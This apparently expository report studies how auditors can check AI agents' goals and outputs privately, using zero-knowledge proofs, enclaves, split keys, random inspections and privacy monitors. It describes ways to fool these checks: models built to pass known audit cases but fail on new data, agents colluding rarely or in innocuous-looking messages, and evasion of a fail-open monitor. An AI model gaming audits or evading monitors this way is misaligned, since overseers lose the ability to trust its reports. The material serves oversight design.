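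Only one named auditor can check the proof. This stops a dishonest agent from looking for a more lenient auditor, but it also means the auditor can't use the proof to convince anyone else.

The table compares the costs. The times come from different computers, so only the large differences matter.

| What the proof shows | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
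| Two outputs of up to 1,024 characters match closely enough | 174 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Two outputs of up to 4,096 characters match closely enough | 750 ms | 1.3 ms |
| A model with 7 billion parameters computed an output | About 120 s | About 10 ms |
| A model with 13 billion parameters computed an output | About 15 minutes | Not given |

The comparison takes little computation because it leaves out the hard part, which is proving that the declared model produced the second output. Zhou acknowledges this gap, and because of it the auditor has to trust whoever ran the model.

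The method also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer twice, and many do not. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, with settings meant to remove randomness. The average match between two runs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The threshold that best separated one model from another was 0.146, so an honest agent running on Kimi K2.5 would often fail. Comparing answers by position is also fragile, because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Zhou suggests combining several measures of similarity, but the proof covers only the comparison by position.

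### A trusted place

A secure enclave avoids most of this overhead. It is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The processor signs a certificate that identifies the program.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rules from applicants (the rivals), who could otherwise write for the model instead of doing good science. But an appeals board (the auditor) must be able to check that the agency followed its own rules.

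The process works as follows:

1. The agency publishes signed fingerprints of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software before any evaluation begins.
2. The processor starts the enclave, computes fingerprints of what it has loaded, and signs them with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. Software outside the enclave removes hidden text and other tricks from the application and logs what it removed.
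4. The model scores the cleaned application inside the enclave, which signs the scores together with fingerprints of the original and cleaned files.
5. The appeals board compares all the fingerprints with the published ones and with the file that the applicant submitted.

If everything matches, the board knows that the approved model and rules processed that application, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. It does not need to see the model or the rules. The certificate does not show that the model is accurate or the rules fair, so an agency that consistently applied bad rules would still get valid certificates.

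The board also has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to have made no serious mistakes in the hardware. Someone who runs the computer may still learn something from the timing of the work. The board must also trust whoever keeps the list of approved fingerprints. Bicakci recommends an independent body, because an agency that kept its own list could approve whatever it had used. The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements, so the overhead of running a large model this way remains unknown.

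A fingerprint can reveal a secret that has few possible values. If the purchasing agent's instructions followed a known template and only the price ceiling varied, a seller could compute the fingerprint for every price from 1 to 1,000 dollars and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the instructions before computing the fingerprint prevents this, which is also why the commitment above includes r.

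A market operator could use the same technology to audit agents. Each company would load its agent's instructions and logs into an enclave, the operator would load a test program, and the enclave would release only the verdict. Bicakci describes earlier work by Schnabl and colleagues that runs safety tests on AI models in a similar way. The test could be a language model that reads the logs and judges whether they show a pact, whereas a test run through a zero-knowledge proof would have to be simple arithmetic.

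The company would have to inspect the test program first, because an operator who could choose the questions freely would need only three yes-or-no answers to identify which of seven possible price ceilings was the real one.

### True proofs about false data

A proof about a committed number doesn't show that the number matches the agent's actual order or goal. Gopalakrishna's trading agent could commit to an order of 5 million dollars, prove that it is below the cap, and then place an order for 12 million. Similarly, a price-fixing agent could commit to the number of a lawful goal and correctly prove that this number is not on the forbidden list.

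Gopalakrishna suggests generating the proof where the original data is stored, so that the agent never handles the number, and having the data's owner sign the commitment. A stronger version combines the proof with an enclave. The enclave's certificate includes a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof includes a fingerprint of the certificate, so nobody can replace either one. The auditor then knows which program read the number. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated certificate authority, not with real enclave hardware.

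The auditor still doesn't know what data that program was given. Some enclaves have no network connection and receive everything through the host computer, whose owner may be the party under audit. The program therefore needs an encrypted connection from inside the enclave to the original database, so that the computer's owner can delay the data but can't change it.

False data can also come from another agent. Zhou proves that if one agent in a chain can't be verified, nobody can trace a later agent's results back to a legitimate source, even if that later agent can be verified. Suppose a subcontracted pricing agent falsely reports that steel is worth 600 dollars a tonne. The purchasing agent can prove that it processed this figure correctly, but the resulting bid may still serve a cartel.

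These remedies work best for facts that someone already records for another reason, such as an order or a bank balance. Goals are harder to audit. The company's instructions to its agent are in a file, but two managers could make a pact over the phone that no database would contain.

### Certified models that behave differently in use

A company could have one model certified and then use another. A commitment to the certified model can prevent this if the company also proves that each output came from that model. These proofs take minutes even for small models. An enclave can provide similar assurance with much less computation if the auditor trusts the hardware.

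A company can also mislead an auditor without switching models. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied audits in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its secret model performs well on a set of test cases. They found that a company that knows the test cases in advance can build a model that passes but behaves quite differently elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the model had achieved the required score on the audit data.

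Luck and colleagues produced misleading certificates of fairness and differential privacy as well as accuracy, and standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the manipulation. Of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed, three were vulnerable, three were resistant, and three would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as their descriptions suggest it would.

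Their remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases that the company has never seen. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time on new cases has practically no chance of scoring 95 per cent on 100 of them. The auditor can't reuse the cases if the company learned much about them during the audit, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. A market that certifies purchasing agents therefore can't use a fixed, public set of negotiation exercises.

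New cases are a weaker defence against rare behaviour. An agent that colludes in one deal out of a hundred would pass 50 randomly chosen checks about 61 per cent of the time. Zhou's replay checks have the same limit. If an agent passes 50 of them, the auditor can say with 99 per cent confidence only that its outputs differ from the declared model's on no more than about 9 per cent of similar requests. With 200 checks, the figure falls to 2.3 per cent. An agent could also collude only in situations that the auditor's sample doesn't include, where these percentages don't apply.

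### Dangers missing from the list

If the forbidden list contains "hold the price at 600 dollars under a pact", an agent whose pact sets the price at 620 can truthfully prove that its goal is not on the list. So can a group of buyers who take turns winning. An auditor who read the agent's instructions might notice that the goal resembles a forbidden one, but an auditor who sees only a zero-knowledge proof can't, because the proof shows only that the goal is not on the list.

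Another weakness of the proof above is that an agent could pass it by committing to a number that doesn't represent any goal. A list of permitted goals avoids both problems, and the agent can use a related kind of proof to show that its goal is on the list without revealing which one it is. The drawback is that honest companies with unusual goals would have to ask the operator to add those goals, and each request would reveal something about the company's plans.

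Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of power. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governing team signs each rule, because an agent that wrote its own rules could set a limit too high for it ever to break. But the paper leaves open who should be on the team, how it should introduce new rules, and whether a failed proof should block a transaction or refer it to a person.

### Stating a learned goal

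A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement. Gopalakrishna's system can handle ranges, lists, thresholds and combinations of these, but not questions of judgement such as whether a message is appropriate for a client. Whether an agent is trying to fix prices is closer to a question of judgement.

The goal of a simple planning program is an entry in a file, and the program's owner can commit to it. A language-model agent has written instructions, which its owner can also commit to, but its behaviour also depends on what it learned in training. Nobody can point to the part of a model's billions of parameters that contains its goal. Observing the model's behaviour doesn't identify the goal either, because many reward functions would fit the same behaviour.

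One alternative is to prove what an agent can do. Zhou describes certificates that cover an agent's model, its tools and the limits on its authority. An agent can keep parts of its certificate hidden and still prove that they satisfy a rule, for example that its model is on an approved list. The proof takes about 15 milliseconds to produce and 14 to check. The certificate becomes invalid if the agent acquires a new tool. A similar proof might show that a purchasing agent has no tool for contacting competing buyers, but it would not rule out a pact that the agent's owners had made themselves.

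Another option is to give the auditor a statement about the agent's behaviour instead of its goal. This could help with the purchasing agent that refuses to go above 600 dollars. Suppose the market requires every company to commit to its price ceiling before bargaining starts. If a company's agent walks away from a final offer of 700 dollars, the agent has to prove to the auditor that the ceiling was below 700. An honest agent with a ceiling of 650 can do this in milliseconds without revealing the exact figure, but a price-fixer that committed to its real ceiling of 1,000 can't.

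The price-fixer could commit to a ceiling of 600 dollars from the start, so the auditor would need evidence that the ceiling was real. A signed copy of the budget approved by the company's finance department would help, because a false budget would cause the company problems elsewhere. An honest agent that walked away from an acceptable offer as a bargaining tactic would also fail the test. The market would have to forbid that tactic or accept some false alarms.

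## How designers weigh secrecy against inspection

Suppose an agent must decide whether to cooperate with strangers. It gains 4 points if it cooperates with an honest partner, loses 2 if it cooperates with an exploiter, and gets nothing if it refuses. If a share h of the strangers is honest, cooperating earns 4h − 2(1 − h) points on average, which is positive only if h is more than one third. If only 25 per cent are honest, an agent that cooperates would lose half a point on average, so nobody cooperates.

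An audit can change this. Suppose it flags a share d of the exploiters and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the honest agents, and the agent cooperates only with strangers who pass. For each stranger it meets, it earns on average

0.25 × 0.95 × 4 − 0.75 × (1 − d) × 2 = 0.95 − 1.5(1 − d)

This is positive if the detection rate d is above about 37 per cent. At 50 per cent, the agent earns 0.20 points per stranger, and 39 per cent of those who pass are honest.

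Now suppose the designer adds noise to everyone's messages to protect their privacy and make their deals safer, but the noise cuts the detection rate to 20 per cent. The share of honest agents among those who pass falls to 28 per cent, and cooperating loses 0.25 points per stranger. Agents stop cooperating, so the honest ones lose their deals.

Leaving out the privacy measure can do the same damage. Suppose an honest agent also gains 4 from a deal and loses 10 if a rival learns its goal. It passes the audit 95 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is 3.8. If audits leak goals to rivals 20 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 2, so it still takes part. At 40 per cent, the expected loss is 4, so it stays away.

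Exploiters may have no such secret to lose, so they remain. If half of the honest agents leave, the honest share drops from 25 to 14 per cent, and the audit then has to catch 68 per cent of exploiters to make cooperation worthwhile. The same test, which catches 50 per cent, is no longer good enough.

The designer therefore has to keep both the detection rate high enough and the leaks rare enough. Usually, improving one worsens the other, but sometimes both improve together, as in the power network where withholding some measurements improved detection.

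### What secrecy protects

An honest agent's most ordinary reason for secrecy is bargaining. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) models deals in which one side, if it learned the other's type, would offer terms no better for the other than walking away. It also finds that being able to prove its type can leave an agent worse off, even though nobody forces it to do so.

This can happen even though the agent is free to stay silent, because others draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a buyer has one of seven equally likely price ceilings, evenly spaced from 700 to 1,000 dollars, and the part costs the seller 300. If buyers cannot prove their ceilings, the seller does best to charge 700 dollars and sell to everyone, and buyers pay 150 dollars less than their ceiling on average. If buyers can prove their ceilings, and sellers come to assume that any buyer without a proof can pay 1,000 dollars,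 a silent buyer faces a price of 1,000 dollars and a buyer who proves its ceiling faces a price equal to that ceiling, so neither saves anything.

That is only one possible outcome. In others, according to *From Design to Disclosure*, the agent does as well as if it could commit in advance to a policy on what to reveal. But designers can't be sure which outcome will emerge, so those who introduce proofs about goals into a market should consider who can demand them. Introducing a proof that only the auditor can check doesn't give sellers a reason to expect one.

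Secrecy also protects an agent from the auditor. An official could sell a company's price ceiling, and a public authority that buys parts itself could use what it learned from auditing other buyers.

The best reply to these dangers is that secrecy also hurts the honest agent. If partners can't tell it from an exploiter, they refuse to deal with it, as in the opening example. And the agent can guard against them without hiding everything. For example, an auditor who learns only that the agent's goal is lawful has little information to sell.

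### What openness makes possible

Openness can assure partners that an agent is honest, and can also make its promises credible. Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in 2004, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his version, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, but a player with hidden code could not make that promise.

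An agent may have to expose a weakness along with the promise. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and country 1 doesn't know which. To see how this leads to war, take some invented numbers. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins 30 per cent of the time if weak and 70 per cent if strong.

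A weak country 2 would settle for a share of 0.2, and a strong one for 0.6. Country 1 can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain. Or it can offer 0.2, keep 0.8 if country 2 is weak, and fight a war worth 0.2 to it if country 2 is strong. The low offer is better for country 1 on average if the chance of a strong opponent is below two thirds. If country 1 makes that offer and the opponent is strong, both countries suffer the losses of a war that accurate information would have prevented.

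Inspectors could provide that information, but they would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 0.2 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 0.3 from one on the wrong place. With even odds of picking the right place, it would expect to lose and would not attack. After an inspection it would know where to strike, and would attack. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspectors, and the war still happens.

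DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before revealing anything. Country 2's device might reveal everything to country 1 only if country 1's device is bound to accept a split of 0.35 to 0.65 and not to exploit the weak point. Both countries then do better than in the war, which was worth 0.2 to country 1 and 0.6 to country 2. If country 1 submits any other device, it learns nothing and country 2 plays its best punishment.

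DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any outcome that the players could reach together, as long as each player does at least as well as it would if the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Earlier theory required that no player could gain by lying about its type. That condition is unnecessary here because players can stay silent but cannot prove something false.

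Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would be of little use, since two companies rarely run the same code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that run each other to see what they would do. To prevent an endless regress, each program has a small chance ε of disclosing and cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes all copies do this together. A cheat can exploit this, but its gain is at most

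u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent of u.

A smaller ε makes the programs safer but slower. They are certain to stop only after the signal has triggered unconditional cooperation at two levels in a row. This takes about 10,100 levels on average if ε is 1 per cent and 110 if ε is 10 per cent, but the larger ε raises the limit on the cheat's gain to 23 per cent. Since each program calls others at every level, a practical version would need a way to avoid repeated work.

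Reading an agent's code may also reveal its secrets before it has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box, in which copies of the agents read each other in full and report only what their devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a degree of transparency and an ability to commit that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had. Independently trained agents might not even understand each other's commitments.

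Conditional disclosure makes it safe for an agent to reveal a weak point by having whoever learns of it promise not to exploit it. This protects the agent only to the extent that the promise holds.

### Inspections that reveal weakness

States have faced this problem for a century without any such device. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because an inspection that shows whether a state is complying usually also reveals information that would help an enemy.

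In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, G is what a cheating state gains by having the weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its incentive to cheat.

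If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the other state has to detect cheating at least a third of the time. If the weapon is more decisive and G is 80, it has to detect cheating two thirds of the time. Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to do this. If they aren't, the first state can admit inspectors, which raises τ but may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If those prospects improve enough, the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

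Surprisingly, the model implies that without this side effect of inspections, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The first state could open up until the other was likely enough to detect cheating, and detection would never have to be certain. This holds even if the first state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. If the other state noticed cheating at once, both would end up where they would have been without a deal, and both prefer the deal.

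Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so nobody needed inspectors. They did not agree on limits for armies and air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain opposed inspections because it feared revealing how low its stocks of war material were, which would have made its guarantee of France's security against Germany less credible to France.

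In Iraq, the side effect was more dangerous, because American officials took the country's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept blocking them, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. That office had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But Saddam could also fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

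How strongly a refusal to be inspected suggests guilt depends on how often innocent agents would also refuse. If an auditor thinks an agent is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and guilty agents always refuse, a refusal raises that probability to 91 per cent when 10 per cent of innocent agents would refuse, but to only 53 per cent when 90 per cent would refuse because inspection endangers them. The auditor therefore can't interpret a refusal without knowing how much the inspection would harm an innocent agent.

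The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that inspection can be useful without exposing every secret. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans considered the remaining risk acceptable. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves can similarly let software auditors check specific claims about a system without seeing its confidential details.

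Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, though the arms races in them account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents clearly show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is harder to show that they would have agreed without that worry, and the claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided cannot be tested. In a later book, Vaynman emphasises a different influence, uncertainty caused by domestic political change, which leads some rivals to accept lightly monitored agreements as a hedge and others to take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

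### Cartels that keep secrets from their own members

Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) that a cartel can sometimes earn more if its members know less about each other. Members have to check that the others are keeping to the pact, but better information also helps a member choose when to cheat.

Suppose two sellers agree to stay out of each other's cities. Demand in each city is worth 40 or 160 each month with equal probability, and only the local seller knows which. A seller who raids the other's city takes that month's demand, but the pact then collapses, which costs the raider 120 in future profits. A seller who can't see the other's sales expects a raid to bring in 100, so it doesn't raid. If the sellers share their sales figures, each can wait for a month when a raid is worth 160, and the pact breaks down.

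The result depends on the raid being obvious to the local seller. If sellers could cheat without anyone noticing, the cartel would need its members to share sales figures, as the conventional view holds. A market operator therefore can't assume that agents who keep their sales private from each other are competing. Publishing everyone's sales could also have different effects in different markets, tempting members of one cartel to cheat but helping those of another enforce their pact.

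### Designing the inspection

Between full openness and complete secrecy, a designer can vary five things:

- what the auditor asks,
- who may see the answer,
- when they may see it,
- who has to consent, and
- what happens after a positive finding.

Narrowing the auditor's question usually protects the agent most. The missile sensor revealed one fact about each missile, and a proof that an agent's goal is not on a forbidden list reveals one fact about the agent. But the auditor will miss dangers that nobody thought to list.

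If the auditor needs the full record, the designer can prevent any one person from opening it. Suppose the agent encrypts its log with a numeric key s. It picks two random numbers a and b, and gives holder number x the remainder when s + ax + bx² is divided by a large prime. Any three holders can solve for s because they have three equations with three unknowns, but two holders together learn nothing about it.

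If five holders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking their share of the key, the chance that at least three leak is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder of the whole key. The auditor can still usually open the log, because even if each holder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, at least three can help in 99 per cent of cases. But if the same government can put pressure on all five, their risks are not independent and the scheme offers much less protection. Whoever opens the log still sees all of it. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties with partial logs could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

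A simpler option is to delay inspection. A price ceiling loses much of its value once the deal is done, so an agent could immediately publish a fingerprint of its log, with a long random number added, and open the log a month later. The fingerprint prevents the agent from rewriting the log in the meantime. But a pact that takes 1,000 dollars a day from sellers will have taken 30,000 by then. If the audit catches 90 per cent of pacts, the penalty has to exceed about 33,000 dollars to make such a pact unprofitable. A long-term strategy may also still be worth stealing after a month.

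Random inspection also relies on penalties. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the idea to security games, in which a defender commits to a random pattern of checks and an attacker who knows the odds chooses the best response. Los Angeles International Airport began using one such system, ARMOR, in 2007.

Suppose an agent gains 300 dollars by cheating in a deal, a full inspection catches 90 per cent of cheats, and the fine is 10,000 dollars. Cheating then doesn't pay if the operator inspects more than 3.3 per cent of deals. At about that rate, an honest agent keeps its goal private in the other 96.7 per cent. If inspections have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it pays an average of about 17 dollars per deal in wrongful fines. Inspecting every deal and setting the fine at 333 dollars would deter cheating equally well, with the same average wrongful fine. Rare inspections with heavy fines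 therefore protect privacy better, but they don't reduce the average wrongful fine, and they concentrate wrongful fines on a few agents.

Random checks don't deter an agent that can't pay the fine, or whose operator can disappear and return under another name. They are also a poor way to identify exploiters among unfamiliar agents. In the opening example, testing only half of the agents would lower the detection rate from 50 to 25 per cent, and cooperation would end unless the threat of inspection deterred exploiters.

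Consent matters because an agent can often refuse to take part. A market can make inspection a condition of entry, but honest agents with valuable secrets may then stay out. They are more likely to accept if the operator fixes the procedure in advance, including what inspectors will ignore and what they will delete. An agent's principal can't consent on behalf of everyone whose data is in the agent's logs, which may include customers and suppliers.

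An operator can respond to a positive test by inspecting the agent before deciding whether to punish it. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 purchasing agents fix prices, and the test catches 90 per cent of the guilty and flags 5 per cent of the innocent. If the operator opens full logs only for flagged agents, it reads 67 logs instead of 1,000, but it misses two price-fixers. Of the 980 honest agents, 931 keep their logs private. The operator also has to decide how much of its evidence to publish. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Carnegie and Carson on how revealing evidence that a state broke an agreement can make later violations harder to detect.

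When detection is weak, the designer can limit how much an exploiter can take. With a detection rate of 20 per cent, cooperation in the opening example loses 0.25 points per stranger. If a deposit cuts the loss to each exploiter who gets through from 2 points to 1.5, cooperation becomes worthwhile again, gaining 0.05 points per stranger. The limit has to reduce losses by a larger proportion than it reduces gains. Halving the size of every deal would not help, because it would also halve the gains from honest partners.

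The following table compares these options.

| Option | What a rival learns | What the auditor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record open to everyone | Everything in it | Everything in it | Honest agents with valuable secrets stay away |
| Record closed to everyone | Nothing from it | Nothing from it | Nobody can tell exploiters from honest agents |
| One restricted question | At most, that the agent passed | The answer | Misses dangers that nobody asked about |
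| Split key | Nothing, unless enough holders leak | Everything, if enough holders agree | Holders may share the same loyalties |
| Delayed release | Nothing until the release | Everything, but late | Harm continues in the meantime |
| Random inspection | Nothing, unless an inspection leaks | Everything about a few deals | Depends on fear of the penalty |
| Conditional disclosure | Everything, once bound not to exploit it | The same, if the devices include the auditor | Needs promises that nobody can break |
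| Limit on harm | The limit, if it is public | Nothing about the goal | Restricts honest agents too |

A designer can combine several of the options in the table. For example, the operator of the purchasing market could ask every agent one restricted question, hold the full logs under a split key, and open them only for agents that fail and for a small random sample of the rest. The random sample would give the operator some chance of finding pacts that the question didn't cover. None of the options helps if the record doesn't contain the evidence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can coordinate in ways that look the same as harmless conversation, even to someone who reads every message.

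### Full logs and data minimisation

Every option that lets an auditor review an agent's past actions requires someone to keep a log, but data-protection law can restrict what that log keeps. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, summarises the law's governing principles as data minimisation and purpose limitation. An organisation should collect, keep and disclose no more than it needs for a stated purpose. European data-protection law protects people, so it would not cover a company's price ceiling as such, but an agent's logs may also contain customers' names, colleagues' emails and whatever else the agent read during its work.

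The law doesn't rule out logs, since auditing can itself be a stated purpose. The question is how much logging an audit needs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest recording selectively, removing personal details, encrypting entries or storing only fingerprints of them, but they have not established which of these methods leave enough evidence for a sound verdict.

One approach is to log only what is needed to check the rules. If a market bans buyers' agents from sending price ceilings to competing buyers, the log has to record the sender, the recipient, the time, and whether the message contained a ceiling, but not the rest of the text. Nian and colleagues call this a policy-scoped schema. It keeps little personal data, but the operator has to trust the program that decides whether a message contains a ceiling, because nobody can later check its decisions against the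 original messages.

A minimal log also can't be used to answer questions that its designers didn't anticipate. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned about the agents' motives from their messages and written reasoning, and a log that covered only a list of known rules might have kept neither. A compromise would be to keep the short log for years and the full one, encrypted, for a few weeks. Serious incidents tend to come to light quickly, but slow ones such as price-fixing may not, so deleting the full log after a few weeks could make the slow ones harder to audit.

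Storing only fingerprints of the full log is a weaker compromise than it seems, because no one can recover a log from its fingerprint once the company has deleted it.

### Privacy rules as instructions and as mechanisms

A company may also want to stop its own agent from revealing too much, and the easiest way is to tell it not to. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works using 389 tasks in which agents used real email, chat, calendar and other software filled with invented records. An agent might have to read several messages about a colleague and then write to someone who should learn only some of that information.

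Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed protected information in 46.8 per cent of tasks when they had no privacy measure. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced this to 43.0 per cent.

Wang and Zhang then added a second model that monitored the agent while it worked:

1. After each round of reading, the monitor lists the pieces of information the agent has seen. For each, it notes who sent it, who is meant to receive it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and under what conditions it may be shared.
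2. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor checks the proposed message against the list and a privacy rule.
3. It lets each piece of information through, replaces it with something less specific, or blocks it.

The researchers tested three rules for what agents could share. The first protected anything that identified a person other than the user. The second, data minimisation, allowed agents to share only what the task required. The third allowed them to share a fact only if it was appropriate for that recipient and purpose. With the monitor in place, agents leaked information in 26.5, 19.7 and 17.8 per cent of tasks respectively. They remained almost as helpful, averaging 2.55 to 2.59 out of 3, compared with 2.60 without any protective measure.

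The same rules reduced leaks much less when Wang and Zhang only gave them to the agents as instructions. Across the four models they tested this way, the leak rate averaged about 48 per cent of tasks without any measure, 40.7 per cent with the rules as instructions, and 21.7 per cent with the monitor enforcing them.

The monitor added a second model, a structured list and the power to block all at once, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. Wang and Zhang suspect that the list mattered more than the blocking, but they did not test this. The quality of the monitor clearly mattered. In another test with two models, switching the monitor to the weaker one raised the leak rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, while switching the agent made no significant difference.

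The monitor's main weakness was its incomplete list of protected facts. Under the third rule, the list covered only 70.5 per cent of the protected facts that the agent had read, and the monitor could not block a fact that was not on the list. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend a related approach, information-flow control, in which every piece of data carries a label that follows it as the agent combines it with other data. Among the protections they compare, only this one addresses both secrets that emerge from combining harmless facts and secrets that someone can infer over a whole session. They argue that filtering the final answer is not enough, because an agent can also leak information through its database queries, memory and messages to other agents.

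The exact leak rates are uncertain. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each message leaked, and they agreed least often about the condition that performed best. No human has checked their verdicts. The tasks also concerned personal facts rather than goals, and each involved a single agent that did not intend to leak. An agent that wanted to tell a competitor its price ceiling could look for wording that the monitor would miss, and would find this easier if it could read the monitor's explanations of its decisions. Wang and Zhang designed the monitor to let messages through if it fails, so they advise against relying on it to stop an adversary who can make it fail.

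A monitor of this kind keeps secrets from outsiders by reading everything the agent reads. The purchasing company could run one to hide its price ceiling from sellers, but the monitor's list would then record in detail what the agent knew and whom it tried to tell. That list would be very useful to both a competition authority and a seller.
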